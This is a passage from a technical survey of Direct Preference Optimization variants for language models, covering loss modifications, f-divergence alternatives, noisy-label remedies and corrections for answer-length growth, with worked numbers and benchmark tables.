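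If the best checkpoint is the first one saved, quality may have peaked earlier, and a repeat run with a lower learning rate or earlier checkpoints could show whether it did. If quality is still rising at the end of the run with the smallest β, a smaller β or longer training may improve it further.

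## Adding terms to the loss or changing its divergence

β and the stopping point control how far DPO moves a model, but they do nothing about a fall that both responses share, because the loss depends only on the gap between them. Many researchers have therefore changed the loss itself. Write u_w and u_l for the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. The DPO margin is then m = β(u_w − u_l), and each step pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down with the same strength, βσ(−m).

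### Anchoring the preferred response

The simplest change adds an SFT term for the preferred response:

loss = −log σ(m) − λ log π_θ(y_w|x).

The idea of adding an imitation term to the loss is about as old as DPO. Liu and colleagues describe two methods from the same period, SLiC-HF and RRHF, that combined a ranking loss with imitation of a good response. The developers of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron later added an SFT term to their preference training. Some papers call the combination RPO, for regularised preference optimisation.

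The SFT term gives the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability a constant weight λ, whereas DPO's weight on the same gradient shrinks as the margin grows. With β = 0.1, DPO's weight starts at 0.05, so an SFT term with λ = 1 has 20 times as much weight at the first step. This assumes both terms sum token log-probabilities. If the SFT term averages them instead, its weight on a 100-token response is 100 times smaller, so the same λ can have very different effects in different software.

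The SFT term has done little to improve quality on general benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with and without it, and plain DPO scored higher on all four of their measures, though sometimes only slightly. On Anthropic-HH, for example, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the dataset's preferred ones in 71.1 per cent of comparisons after plain DPO and 66.5 per cent with the SFT term. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) compared the two losses in four set-ups with Llama-3-8B models. The SFT term lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.2, 1.0 and 3.4 points in three of them and raised it by 1.8 in the fourth. The best case for the term remains the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, where it prevented a harmful fall in refusals.

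Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for these mixed results in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Cohere's Command R models, of 7 and 35 billion parameters, trying DPO with three values of β and four of λ, and used a reward model to judge the answers to 433 prompts. The SFT term hardly affected the quality of the answers when it hardly changed the probability of preferred responses. When it raised that probability, quality could fall, because the best models gave preferred responses a probability in the middle of the range. Models that gave preferred responses a higher probability did better on two tests of factual recall, so an SFT term may suit tasks that depend on recall better than open-ended ones.

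An SFT term on the preferred response limits suppression of the rejected one only indirectly. With β = 0.1, a margin of 5 requires a gap of 50 nats between the two responses' changes in log-probability. If the preferred response has lost 10 nats, the rejected one must lose 60 to reach that margin. If the SFT term has raised the preferred response by 20 nats, the rejected one need only lose 30, so the push on it weakens sooner. But the SFT term sets no lower limit on the rejected response's probability, and it doesn't protect a good response that a labeller rejected by mistake.

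Rashidinejad and Tian prove this last point with an example that has three possible responses. The starting model favours the best response, but that response appears in few of the comparisons in the data and, by chance, loses them. DPO with an SFT term then lowers its probability, whatever the values of β and λ. The probability is at least about 10 per cent that the trained model's average reward falls by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The SFT term acts only on responses that won a comparison, and raising their probability leaves less for the best response.

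DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies an anchor only when the preferred response has become less likely than under the reference model. It puts a penalty inside the margin:

m = β(u_w − u_l − λ · max(0, −u_w)).

When u_w is zero or more, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. When u_w is negative, the loss pushes the preferred response up 1 + λ times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down. The penalty also shrinks the margin, which keeps both pushes strong for longer. While u_w is negative, DPO-Positive can therefore push the rejected response down harder than DPO would.

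Cal-DPO, from Xiao and colleagues (2024), adds a squared error to the loss for each response, (log-ratio − target)², with a positive target for the preferred response and a negative one for the rejected response. This directly limits suppression, because once the rejected response's log-ratio falls below its target, the squared error pushes it back up. The drawback is that every pair has the same targets, however much the two responses differ in quality. IPO has a similar drawback, although it sets a target only for the gap between the two log-ratios.

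### Pushing less on the rejected response

DPO-Shift, from Yang, Jiang and colleagues, multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1:

loss = −log σ(βu_w − fβu_l).

At every step, the downward push on the rejected response is now f times as strong as the upward push on the chosen one. The factor also makes the loss sensitive to a fall in both log-probabilities, since the margin drops by β(1 − f)k if each falls by k nats. With f above 1, the margin would instead rise without limit as both fell, which may be why a Llama 3-8B model trained with f = 1.05 quickly began to produce unreadable text.

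A smaller f does not guarantee a weaker push on the rejected response, because it also shrinks the margin. The table returns to the pair from the first worked example, with β = 0.1 and log-ratios of −5 and −25. It gives the strength of each push as a multiple of DPO's:

| Loss | Margin | Push up on preferred | Push down on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DPO with SFT term, λ = 0.1 | 2.0 | 9.4 | 1.0 |
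| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | −0.5 | 31.3 | 5.2 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 1.75 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

All of the changed losses favour the preferred response more than DPO does, but none suppresses the rejected one less at this point in training. A model trained with any of them from the start would receive different updates and might never reach these log-ratios. Still, protecting the preferred response is clearly a separate goal from limiting how much the rejected one is suppressed.

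Yang, Jiang and colleagues compare a single training step of DPO-Shift with one of DPO. Under DPO-Shift, the preferred response's log-probability changes by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f)⟨g_w, g_l⟩, where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities. This amount is usually positive, because the inner product is positive in most pairs. The margin changes by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f)(⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖²), which was negative in 81.7 per cent of test pairs. A smaller f therefore tends to raise the preferred response's log-probability but lower the margin, and in their experiments preference accuracy fell as f got smaller.

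They tested ten fixed values of f and six schedules that changed f during training. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions scored from 1 to 10, Llama 3-8B scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with f = 0.9 and 6.12 with f = 0.5. For Qwen 2-7B, no fixed value beat DPO's 6.88, but a schedule that raised f from 0.95 to 1 reached 7.04. The scores of 6.74 and 7.04 are each the best of sixteen settings compared on this same benchmark, so the true gains are probably smaller.

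Their other evidence is less independent. On held-out preferred responses, DPO-Shift with f = 0.95 had a perplexity of 4.5, against 19.0 for DPO, a difference of about 1.4 nats per token. But the method is designed to make such responses more likely, so the lower perplexity confirms that it works as intended without showing that its answers are better. In the head-to-head comparisons, the judge model was also required to assess how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer, which favours DPO-Shift for the same reason.

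#### Sharpness-aware training in logit space

Luo, Deng and colleagues, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss and change where training evaluates its gradient. Their method, logits-SAM, responds to their finding that pushes on rejected responses grow fastest in directions where the loss curves steeply. Let W be the weights of the output layer, which turns hidden embeddings into logits, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. Training minimises

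DPO loss at W + δ · g/‖g‖.

Each step first moves W a short distance δ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the whole model's gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This adds a correction that depends on the curvature of the loss. For the rejected response, the correction slows the growth that causes squeezing. When Pythia-2.8B was trained this way on Reddit summaries, preferred responses gained probability, rejected responses lost it more slowly, and the model's most confident outputs stopped gaining it.

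Ordinary sharpness-aware training perturbs every weight and nearly doubles the training time. Perturbing only the output layer added 2 to 3 per cent. Results improved on most measures:

| Model and test | DPO | DPO with logits-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, Anthropic-HH, win rate against preferred responses | 56.4 | 60.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries, win rate against preferred responses | 34.8 | 36.6 |
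| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 13.1 | 13.9 |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard, win rate | 19.0 | 23.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench, score | 5.49 | 5.79 |

The distance δ needs tuning. The best value on both Pythia datasets was 0.0001, while 0.01 produced worse summaries than plain DPO.

Luo and colleagues also repeated the refusal experiment on Gemma-2B-IT. On the training prompts, the refusal rate was 80.5 per cent before training, 77.0 after DPO and 81.4 after logits-SAM. Keeping only the half of the pairs with the lowest CHES scores raised it to 84.6 per cent, and combining this filter with logits-SAM raised it to 93.2. The held-out rates followed the same order, but they are consistent with a set of only 65 prompts, on which logits-SAM's advantage over DPO would be three refusals. DPO also lowered the refusal rate far less here than in the original experiment, so this was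 a milder test.

### Restoring the missing constraint

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the shared fall to a penalty that DPO applies to too few responses. They split the DPO loss into a part that uses the preference labels and a part that doesn't. For one pair, the split is

−log σ(m) = log 2 − m/2 + D(m), where D(m) = −log 2 − ½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m).

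The term −m/2 widens the margin with constant strength. The penalty D(m) is zero at m = 0 and grows with the gap between the two implicit rewards, whichever response has the higher one. For small margins it is about m²/8, the squared term from the earlier expansion of the loss.

D does not depend on the preference labels, so it could in principle cover every pair of possible responses, which would keep the whole distribution near the reference model. Standard DPO computes D only for the labelled pairs, and this does not prevent the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses from falling together.

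Computing D for every possible response is infeasible, so proximalized preference optimisation (PRO) groups all responses outside the data into one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. The version for preference pairs adds comparisons between each labelled response and the hyper response to DPO's loss, and scores them all as ties. These comparisons need only probabilities that DPO already computes, so they add negligible computation.

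When answers are long, the labelled responses have tiny probabilities, so the hyper response has a probability near 1 under both models and a log-ratio near zero. Each tie therefore pulls a labelled response back towards its reference probability, whether it has risen or fallen, so PRO limits both suppression and displacement. For a single pair with β = 0.1, and with half the weight on the labelled responses and half on the hyper response, the loss is lowest when the preferred response has gained about 5.3 nats and the rejected one has lost about 5.3, whereas DPO's loss for the same pair has no minimum.

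Grouping all unseen responses into one hyper response does little to control how probability is divided among them. Guo and colleagues point out that the optimum fixes the hyper response's total probability, so the probability of any one unseen response can't grow indefinitely. But that total is already close to 1, and training could still move probability from good unseen responses to bad ones without changing it.

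Guo and colleagues compared DPO and PRO by training Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic-HH with β = 0.1. Under DPO, answers grew sharply longer during training and the win rate fell substantially. Under PRO, both stayed close to their first measured values. The judge model, DeepSeek-V3, was told to consider conciseness, so some of the fall in DPO's win rate may be a direct penalty for length.

The same experiment suggests that DPO's missing constraint may not be the only cause of long answers. Guo and colleagues also tested KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad rather than from pairs. Its answers grew from 113.6 to 235.6 on their length measure and its win rate fell by 6.6 points, although they had expected it to be free of the problem.

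With Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback and each method at its best β, PRO's pairwise version scored 20.2 on AlpacaEval 2 with length control, against 18.4 for DPO, and 6.06 against 5.52 on MT-Bench. The largest gain was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. PRO scored 29.0 there and DPO 19.2. The two methods scored nearly the same on AlpacaEval 2 without length control and on three knowledge and reasoning tests.

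PRO adds a setting, α, that controls the strength of the penalty, and a poor choice can ruin a training run. In a test of the version for single labelled responses, the researchers discarded 99 per cent of the good responses. With α at 2.5, the win rate was 5.6 per cent and the outputs contained many repeated and meaningless tokens. Raising α to 17.5 increased the win rate to 57.2 per cent, while making β ten or a hundred times larger did not solve the problem.

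#### Reweighting old pairs to resemble new ones

The importance sampling of Nguyen and colleagues addresses the same gap by correcting for the age of the data. The method multiplies the loss for each pair by

w = exp(u_w + u_l),

the ratio of the pair's probabilities under the current and reference models. If the reference model wrote the responses, the weighted loss is on average the same as the loss on fresh samples. A cap on w limits extreme weights.

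In practice, the weight mostly reduces the influence of pairs whose responses have become less likely. For a pair with log-ratios of −5 and −25, w is exp(−30), or about one ten-trillionth, so the pair has almost no effect on training. If a rejected response loses just 5 nats and the preferred response stays put, the pair's weight falls by a factor of 148. This limits suppression more sharply than DPO's own weighting, which depends on β and does not change when both log-ratios fall by the same amount. Nguyen and colleagues found that the weights shrank during training and compared the effect to early stopping.

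They tested this on Reddit summaries, with a separate reward model in place of human judges. With β = 0.01, DPO and most of the alternatives peaked after 30 to 40 per cent of the data and then got worse. The reweighted version stayed level or kept improving, and its KL divergence settled at about 30 nats. On Anthropic-HH, as judged by GPT-4, the reweighted version had a win rate of 74.0 per cent, compared with 71.1 for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2 it scored 6.3, compared with 5.8 for DPO.

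The method adds almost no computation and one new setting, the cap. Its guarantee requires responses from the reference model, which public preference datasets rarely contain. Once a pair drops out, the model learns nothing more from it, even if the model has not yet learned the right preference.

### Replacing the KL divergence

The KL divergence is one of a family called f-divergences. Let t = π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the ratio of a response's probabilities under the trained and reference models, so that log t is the log-ratio. For a function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence is the sum over all responses of π_ref(y|x) · f(t). Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence.

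Chaoqi Wang and colleagues showed in 2024 that DPO's derivation works for many other members of this family. At the optimum of the RLHF objective with an f-divergence penalty, the reward of each response is βf′(t) plus a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which leaves the f-DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( βf′(t_w) − βf′(t_l) ).

For KL, f′(t) = log t + 1, and the loss is ordinary DPO. Wang and colleagues assumed that f is convex, but Pipano, Sabach and colleagues prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that it need not be. If f is smooth and its slope has a limit at zero, that limit must be minus infinity. This ensures that the best model gives every response nonzero probability, which the derivation requires.

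#### χPO

χPO, from Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025), adds a chi-squared penalty to KL, so that f′(t) = t + log t. The loss also clips the margin to a fixed range. The new term t matters when a response gains probability. A gain of 3 nats makes t about 20, so f′ is about 23, and the response contributes as much to the margin as a gain of 23 nats would in DPO. The push then fades after a much smaller rise.

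If a response loses probability, t is close to zero and f′(t) is almost exactly log t. The χPO loss for the pair with log-ratios of −5 and −25 is therefore nearly the same as DPO's. χPO restrains over-suppression only when the margin comes from preferred responses gaining probability.

χPO's results depend heavily on where the preference pairs come from. In Rashidinejad and Tian's experiments, it scored 7.5 and 9.4 points below DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 when the pairs came from existing datasets. When the pairs were sampled from the starting model, χPO matched DPO in one set-up and beat it by 1.2 points in the other. This fits χPO's theory, which assumes that the preference data come from the starting model. In the summarisation runs by Nguyen and colleagues, χPO was the only existing remedy that avoided over-optimisation at β = 0.01.

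#### A second problem with the same solution

Pipano and colleagues use the f-DPO loss to explain why displacement is possible at all. For one prompt, let S be the set of responses that appear in the data, and consider maximising

average reward − β · (sum over y in S of π_ref(y|x) · f(t)).

This objective penalises changes only to responses in the data, so the model can move probability to any other response without penalty. At the objective's optimum, r(y) − βf′(t) equals the same constant c for every response in S. This constant again cancels, so the defective penalty gives exactly the same f-DPO loss as the intended one.

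Displacement occurs at the optimum of the defective problem. Responses outside S carry no penalty, so c must be at least as large as the highest reward among them. If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as that of a response y in S, then βf′(t) = r(y) − c can't be positive. For KL this means log t + 1 ≤ 0, so the probability of y is at most 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of its reference value. This bound holds for every β and for both preferred and rejected responses.

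A drop of one nat is small compared with the drops in real DPO runs. But the same algebra gives a larger drop when the best unseen response has a higher reward than y. If the difference is g > 0, then log t ≤ −1 − g/β. With β = 0.1 and g = 1, y must lose at least 11 nats.

The assumption about rewards is easy to satisfy, since the data usually contain two responses per prompt and leave a vast number unseen. A more serious limitation is that the result describes exact optima, which training may never reach. The optimum of the intended problem also achieves an equally low loss. The proof therefore shows that the DPO loss permits displacement, but not that it causes it.

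#### SquaredPO

To avoid this bound, Pipano and colleagues look for a function f whose minimum is at t = 1 or higher. SquaredPO uses f(t) = ½(log t)², with its minimum at 1, and the loss becomes

−log σ( β(log t_w)/t_w − β(log t_l)/t_l ).

This is DPO with β divided by t for each response. If a response's log-probability falls by 5 nats, its effective β becomes 148 times larger. The researchers argue that this strengthens the regularisation and counteracts the fall.

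The formula also shows that SquaredPO still relies on suppressing the rejected response to reach a large margin. The quantity (log t)/t peaks at 1/e, when a response has gained one nat of log-probability, so the preferred response can add at most 0.37β to the margin. The rejected response has to supply the rest, but a small fall in its log-probability is enough. With β = 0.01 and the preferred response unchanged, a margin of 5 requires the rejected response to lose 500 nats in DPO and only about 4.7 in SquaredPO.

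They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for up to four epochs with β = 0.01. The win rates below are against the model before training, as judged by GPT-4:

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

SquaredPO clearly prevented the decline, but it hardly improved on the starting model at any point. Because such small falls were enough for a large margin, it may have prevented the decline mainly by changing the model very little. The researchers used a β that is standard for DPO and did not tune it for SquaredPO, so a smaller value might allow more learning. After one epoch, the three methods were almost level on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench.

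Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, though less than under DPO. The methods differed most in how long the declines lasted. Among preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.6 per cent kept losing it in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2 per cent under SquaredPO. SquaredPO adds no new setting, but its main experiments cover only one model and one dataset, and all use LoRA.

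### Guarding against thin data

A model can still learn the wrong preference when its loss keeps every response near the reference model. Rashidinejad and Tian attribute some reward hacking to chance in the labels, and this chance matters most for responses that appear in few comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose reward is lower by 1 wins 27 per cent of the time, so a single comparison is weak evidence.

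They distinguish two kinds of error. In Type I reward hacking, a poor response wins a rare comparison by luck and the model learns to favour it. In Type II, a good response loses by luck and the model learns to avoid it, as in their three-response example. This over-suppression comes from the data and can occur even if the trained model stays close to the reference. They prove that DPO, IPO and χPO are susceptible to both types, though the proof covers only some settings of IPO and χPO.

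POWER, their remedy for Type I, chooses the model that does best against the least favourable reward function that still fits the data reasonably well. It also replaces the KL penalty with a weighted measure of entropy. With weights of one over the response length, the practical version maximises

log σ( β[ℓ_w − ℓ_l + 1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|] ) + ηβℓ_w,

where |y| is a response's length in tokens and ℓ is its average log-probability per token. The last term is a length-normalised SFT term. A poor response that won one lucky comparison gets little support from it, while a good response that won many gets a lot. In an example where a lucky win misleads DPO, POWER finds the best available model if η is large enough. It does not solve Type II, and Rashidinejad and Tian prove that POWER loses more than 0.2 in average reward in their own example.

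For Type II they add dynamic labels. Each label starts at 1, meaning full confidence in the recorded preference. During training it moves at a rate γ towards the value at which the pair would no longer change the model. For pairs that the data seldom cover, the label reaches that value before the model changes much, so the model keeps its original preference. For common pairs, the model learns the recorded preference first. The proof concerns a few responses that labellers compare repeatedly. In most language-model datasets each pair occurs only once, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply.

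The results below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B models. SimPO is a useful comparison because it also averages log-probabilities per token and drops the reference model, but has no SFT term and uses a fixed margin.

| Preference data | DPO | SimPO | POWER | POWER with dynamic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing pairs | 18.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 | 31.5 |
| HelpSteer2, model's own samples | 40.9 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 47.2 |
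| UltraFeedback, existing pairs | 22.5 | 24.4 | 23.7 | 27.0 |
| UltraFeedback, model's own samples | 44.2 | 43.2 | 46.9 | 49.0 |

POWER with dynamic labels beat DPO by 4.5 to 13 points. In the set-up with the largest gain, SimPO alone achieved about half of it, so much of the benefit may come from averaging over length and dropping the reference model. Dynamic labels added 2 to 3.6 points in every set-up. Because POWER has no reference model in its loss, only these labels keep the trained model near its starting point. Developers also have to tune η and γ as well as β.

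## Measuring and correcting growth in response length

DPO usually makes a model's answers longer, even when the preferred responses in the data are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic-HH and on the TL;DR summaries, with β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. In Anthropic-HH, preferred responses averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76. In TL;DR, the averages were 38 and 35. The trained models' answers were about twice as long on average, and smaller values of β produced longer answers.

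This growth has at least three possible causes, which need different remedies. Labellers may favour longer answers, DPO adds up log-ratios over tokens, and the model may extrapolate to lengths the data do not cover.

### Labels that favour longer answers

A slight preference for length in the labels can change the model a great deal, because DPO's optimum divides rewards by β. Suppose each extra token adds 0.005 to the reward. An answer that is 50 tokens longer then has a reward 0.25 higher, and labellers prefer it 56 per cent of the time. At the optimum, the odds of the model writing the longer answer instead of the shorter one rise by a factor of exp(0.25/β). This factor is 1.6 at β = 0.5, 12 at β = 0.1 and 148 at β = 0.05. RLHF has the same optimum, so a doubling in length is not necessarily due to a flaw in DPO's loss.

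Labels probably don't fully explain the growth in length, though. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) used MultiPref, a public dataset of annotators' judgements. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, annotators chose it about 73 per cent of the time. They favoured responses with Markdown formatting just as strongly. DPO lengthened the answers of a model with 0.5 billion parameters by a third, but did not measurably increase its use of Markdown. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers adjusted the Markdown rate for answer length, but it suggests that DPO amplifies length more easily than another feature that annotators favour equally.

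### A reward summed over tokens

A response's log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so longer responses can have larger totals. Suppose β = 0.1 and the trained model assigns every token in two responses a log-probability 0.05 nats higher than the reference model does. If one response has 400 tokens, its log-ratio is 20 nats and its implicit reward is 2.0. If the other has 200 tokens, its log-ratio is 10 nats and its implicit reward is 1.0. When the longer response is preferred, the margin is 1.0, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better.

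Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that this causes verbosity, because pairs with a longer preferred response get inflated margins and therefore contribute more to the gradient. It is doubtful that inflated margins have this effect, because DPO's weight on a pair, σ(−m), shrinks as the margin m grows. In the example, the weight is 0.27 if the longer response is preferred and 0.73 if the shorter one is. However, longer responses do contain more tokens for DPO to push on. At the first training step, when every pair has a weight of 0.5, DPO pushes up twice as many tokens in a 400-token preferred response as in a 200-token one.

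The effect reverses when log-ratios are negative, as they often are under likelihood displacement. At a log-ratio of −0.05 nats per token, the 400-token response has an implicit reward of −2.0 and the 200-token response −1.0. When the longer response is the preferred one, the pair now has a margin of −1.0 and a weight of 0.73, so training concentrates on the pairs that teach the model to write longer responses.

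Studies differ on which case is typical. Lu and colleagues trained models on two 27,000-pair subsets of UltraFeedback. They report inflated margins where the preferred responses were longer and deflated margins where they were shorter. But *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) plotted DPO's loss on 1,000 random pairs and found larger losses, and therefore smaller margins, when the preferred response was longer. Log-ratios with opposite signs in the two set-ups would explain the difference. Developers can log the average log-ratio per token to find out which case applies to their run.

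### Extrapolation beyond the training lengths

Park and colleagues also tested whether DPO's implicit reward rises with length. The reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46 per cent of its variance on answers the trained models wrote, many of which were unusually long for the dataset. They conclude that the implicit reward goes wrong on unfamiliar text, much as a separate reward model does in RLHF.

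Some of this correlation would appear even in a model with no preference for length. On a model's own samples, the expected log-ratio at each position is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so the total tends to rise with every token.

In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues ran a similar regression for each model size and checkpoint, again on the models' own samples. Length explained more of the variance for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more when the KL budget was small. From the arithmetic alone, one would expect length to explain less at small KL budgets, because near the reference model the average log-ratio per token shrinks faster than its random variation. The results therefore support their hypothesis that models rely more on simple features such as length when they have little capacity or a small KL budget.

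### Whether suppression itself lengthens answers

None of these three causes requires over-suppression. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, go further, arguing that lowering the probability of rejected responses "may not affect response length". They attribute the growth in length to a tendency to raise the probability of longer preferred responses while neglecting shorter ones. Their claim rests on Yan and colleagues' gradient argument, applied to longer and hence less probable responses, and has the same weakness.

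Suppression could still lengthen responses through the end-of-sequence marker. When DPO pushes down a short rejected response, it also pushes down the marker at the end, so the model may learn not to stop there. If a model stops with probability 0.2 after each sentence, its answers average five sentences, and lowering that probability to 0.1 doubles the average to ten. This is a drop of only 0.7 nats in the marker's log-probability, which would be too small to notice in a log-ratio that falls by tens of nats. The repetition problems in TD-DPO and in Yamamoto and Kawahara's work show that the marker can have a large effect.

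No published experiment seems to isolate this effect on ordinary answer length. A direct test would leave the marker of rejected responses out of the loss, keep everything else the same, and compare answer lengths. Guo and colleagues used PRO to keep answers from growing. PRO limits suppression, but it also restrains preferred responses.

Other results are evidence against general drift as the main cause. Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between KL divergence and length. Ferrara and colleagues removed about half of the growth in length by accounting for the annotators' preference for long answers, yet the model still moved as far from the reference model as it did under DPO. These results make a link between suppression and length less likely, but they don't rule it out because KL divergence is only a rough proxy for suppression.

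### Measuring length and quality separately

The basic measurement compares the number of tokens in answers from the trained model and the reference model, using the same held-out prompts and sampling settings. The lengths of the training responses are a poor baseline because the reference model may already write longer or shorter answers than those. The generation limit should be high, since cutting answers off hides further growth. Recording the median and the share of cut-off answers as well as the mean helps distinguish a general increase from a few endless repetitions.

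Length needs checking early in training. In one of Park and colleagues' runs on Anthropic-HH, answers grew to almost twice the length of the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate also peaked within that period, but length kept growing afterwards.

#### The length-controlled win rate

A win rate from a judge model may rise only because the judge tends to choose longer answers. Dubois and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices between the model's answers and those of a fixed baseline, with terms for the model, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the prompt. They then set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted win probabilities over all prompts.

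In a simplified example that leaves out prompt difficulty, the fitted log-odds of a win are 0.2 + 0.8 · tanh(d), where d is the length difference in standard deviations. The tanh keeps extreme differences from dominating. If the model's answers are typically one standard deviation longer, the predicted win rate is 69 per cent. With the length term removed, it is σ(0.2), or 55 per cent.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) notes that the correction made the benchmark harder to manipulate with verbose answers and brought its rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's, which are based on human votes. But the regression doesn't show why the judge preferred the longer answers. If they won because they contained useful detail, the correction removes some credit for real quality. It also relies on extrapolation when a model's answers are longer than the baseline's on nearly every prompt, because there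 are few comparisons at equal length. AdapAlpaca, a variant of AlpacaEval, avoids this problem by matching the lengths of the answers it compares.

#### Judges that dislike long answers

Not every judge favours longer responses. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. For each problem, it used a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded answers averaged 477 words and the concise ones 171. A reward model that scores only correctness should rank both correct answers above the incorrect one equally often.

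All five models showed some bias. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance at ranking concise correct answers above incorrect ones, but it ranked padded correct answers above incorrect ones far more often. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to train models not to favour longer answers went too far.

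The direction may also depend on the task. Three of the five reward models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, and Ferrara and colleagues used another member of that family as their judge. On MultiPref, with an 8-billion-parameter model, that judge's scores rose with answer length. Longer chat answers may have been better, whereas padding a correct solution adds nothing. A judge therefore needs to be tested on the task at hand, for example by having it score padded and trimmed versions of the same answers. So does any reward model that selects the preferred responses for training, since DPO will learn its bias.

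### Penalising length or taking it out of the sum

Park and colleagues proposed R-DPO, which starts from the RLHF objective with a penalty of α for each token. The derivation then runs as before, and the loss for a pair becomes

−log σ( m + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) ),

where m is the DPO margin and |y| is the number of tokens. The plus sign may look wrong for a penalty. It works because the added term accounts for part of a longer response's win, which leaves less for the model to learn. With α = 0.01, a preferred response that is 100 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5, and one that is 100 tokens shorter starts with 0.73.

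At the optimum, the penalty lowers a response's log-probability by α/β nats for each extra token. With α = 0.005 and β = 0.1, a response that is 100 tokens longer becomes 148 times less likely than it would be without the penalty. Halving β with α fixed doubles the reduction per token, so the two settings need tuning together.

BA-DPO, from Ferrara and colleagues, learns the size of the correction. It adds θ to the margin when only the preferred response has a declared attribute, such as being long, and subtracts θ when only the rejected one has it. Training adjusts θ along with the model, starting from zero. Developers can use one θ for all annotators or let it vary by annotator. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, either way, it is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether long answers were better or every annotator shared a bias towards them. They note that starting from the reference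 model in effect treats the shared preference as bias.

Other methods change how the loss adds up tokens:

- LD-DPO, from Liu, Bai and colleagues, takes the length of the shorter response as a cut-off and multiplies the log-probabilities of all later tokens by a setting α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 it is ordinary DPO.
- Equal-length truncation, as in POET (prefix-oriented equal-length training), cuts the longer response to the length of the shorter one. This is almost the same as LD-DPO with α = 0.
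- SamPO, from Lu and colleagues, draws a random sample of tokens from the longer response, as many as the shorter one contains, and sums only those.
- Length-normalised DPO replaces the sum with the average log-ratio per token. It needs a much larger β to compensate.
- SimPO also averages over tokens, but uses plain log-probabilities.

The next table uses the same 400-token and 200-token responses, with β = 0.1. It gives the weight on the pair when every token has a log-ratio of +0.05 or −0.05 nats. A weight of 0.50 means length has no influence. SimPO is absent because it has no log-ratios.

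| Loss | +0.05, longer preferred | +0.05, shorter preferred | −0.05, longer preferred | −0.05, shorter preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| BA-DPO, θ = 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| LD-DPO, α = 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| SamPO, truncation or averaging | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

SamPO, truncation and averaging remove the effect of summing log-ratios over tokens, whether the log-ratios are positive or negative. (For SamPO this holds exactly only because every token in the example has the same log-ratio.) They don't change the labels, so if annotators chose longer answers for their length, the model can still learn that preference from the text. R-DPO and BA-DPO counter a preference for length in the labels, but they still sum the log-ratios.

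Another drawback of truncation is that it always removes the longer response's end-of-sequence marker and keeps the shorter one's. If the shorter response is the rejected one, training discourages the model from stopping early but gives it no example of where the better response ended.

### How well the corrections work

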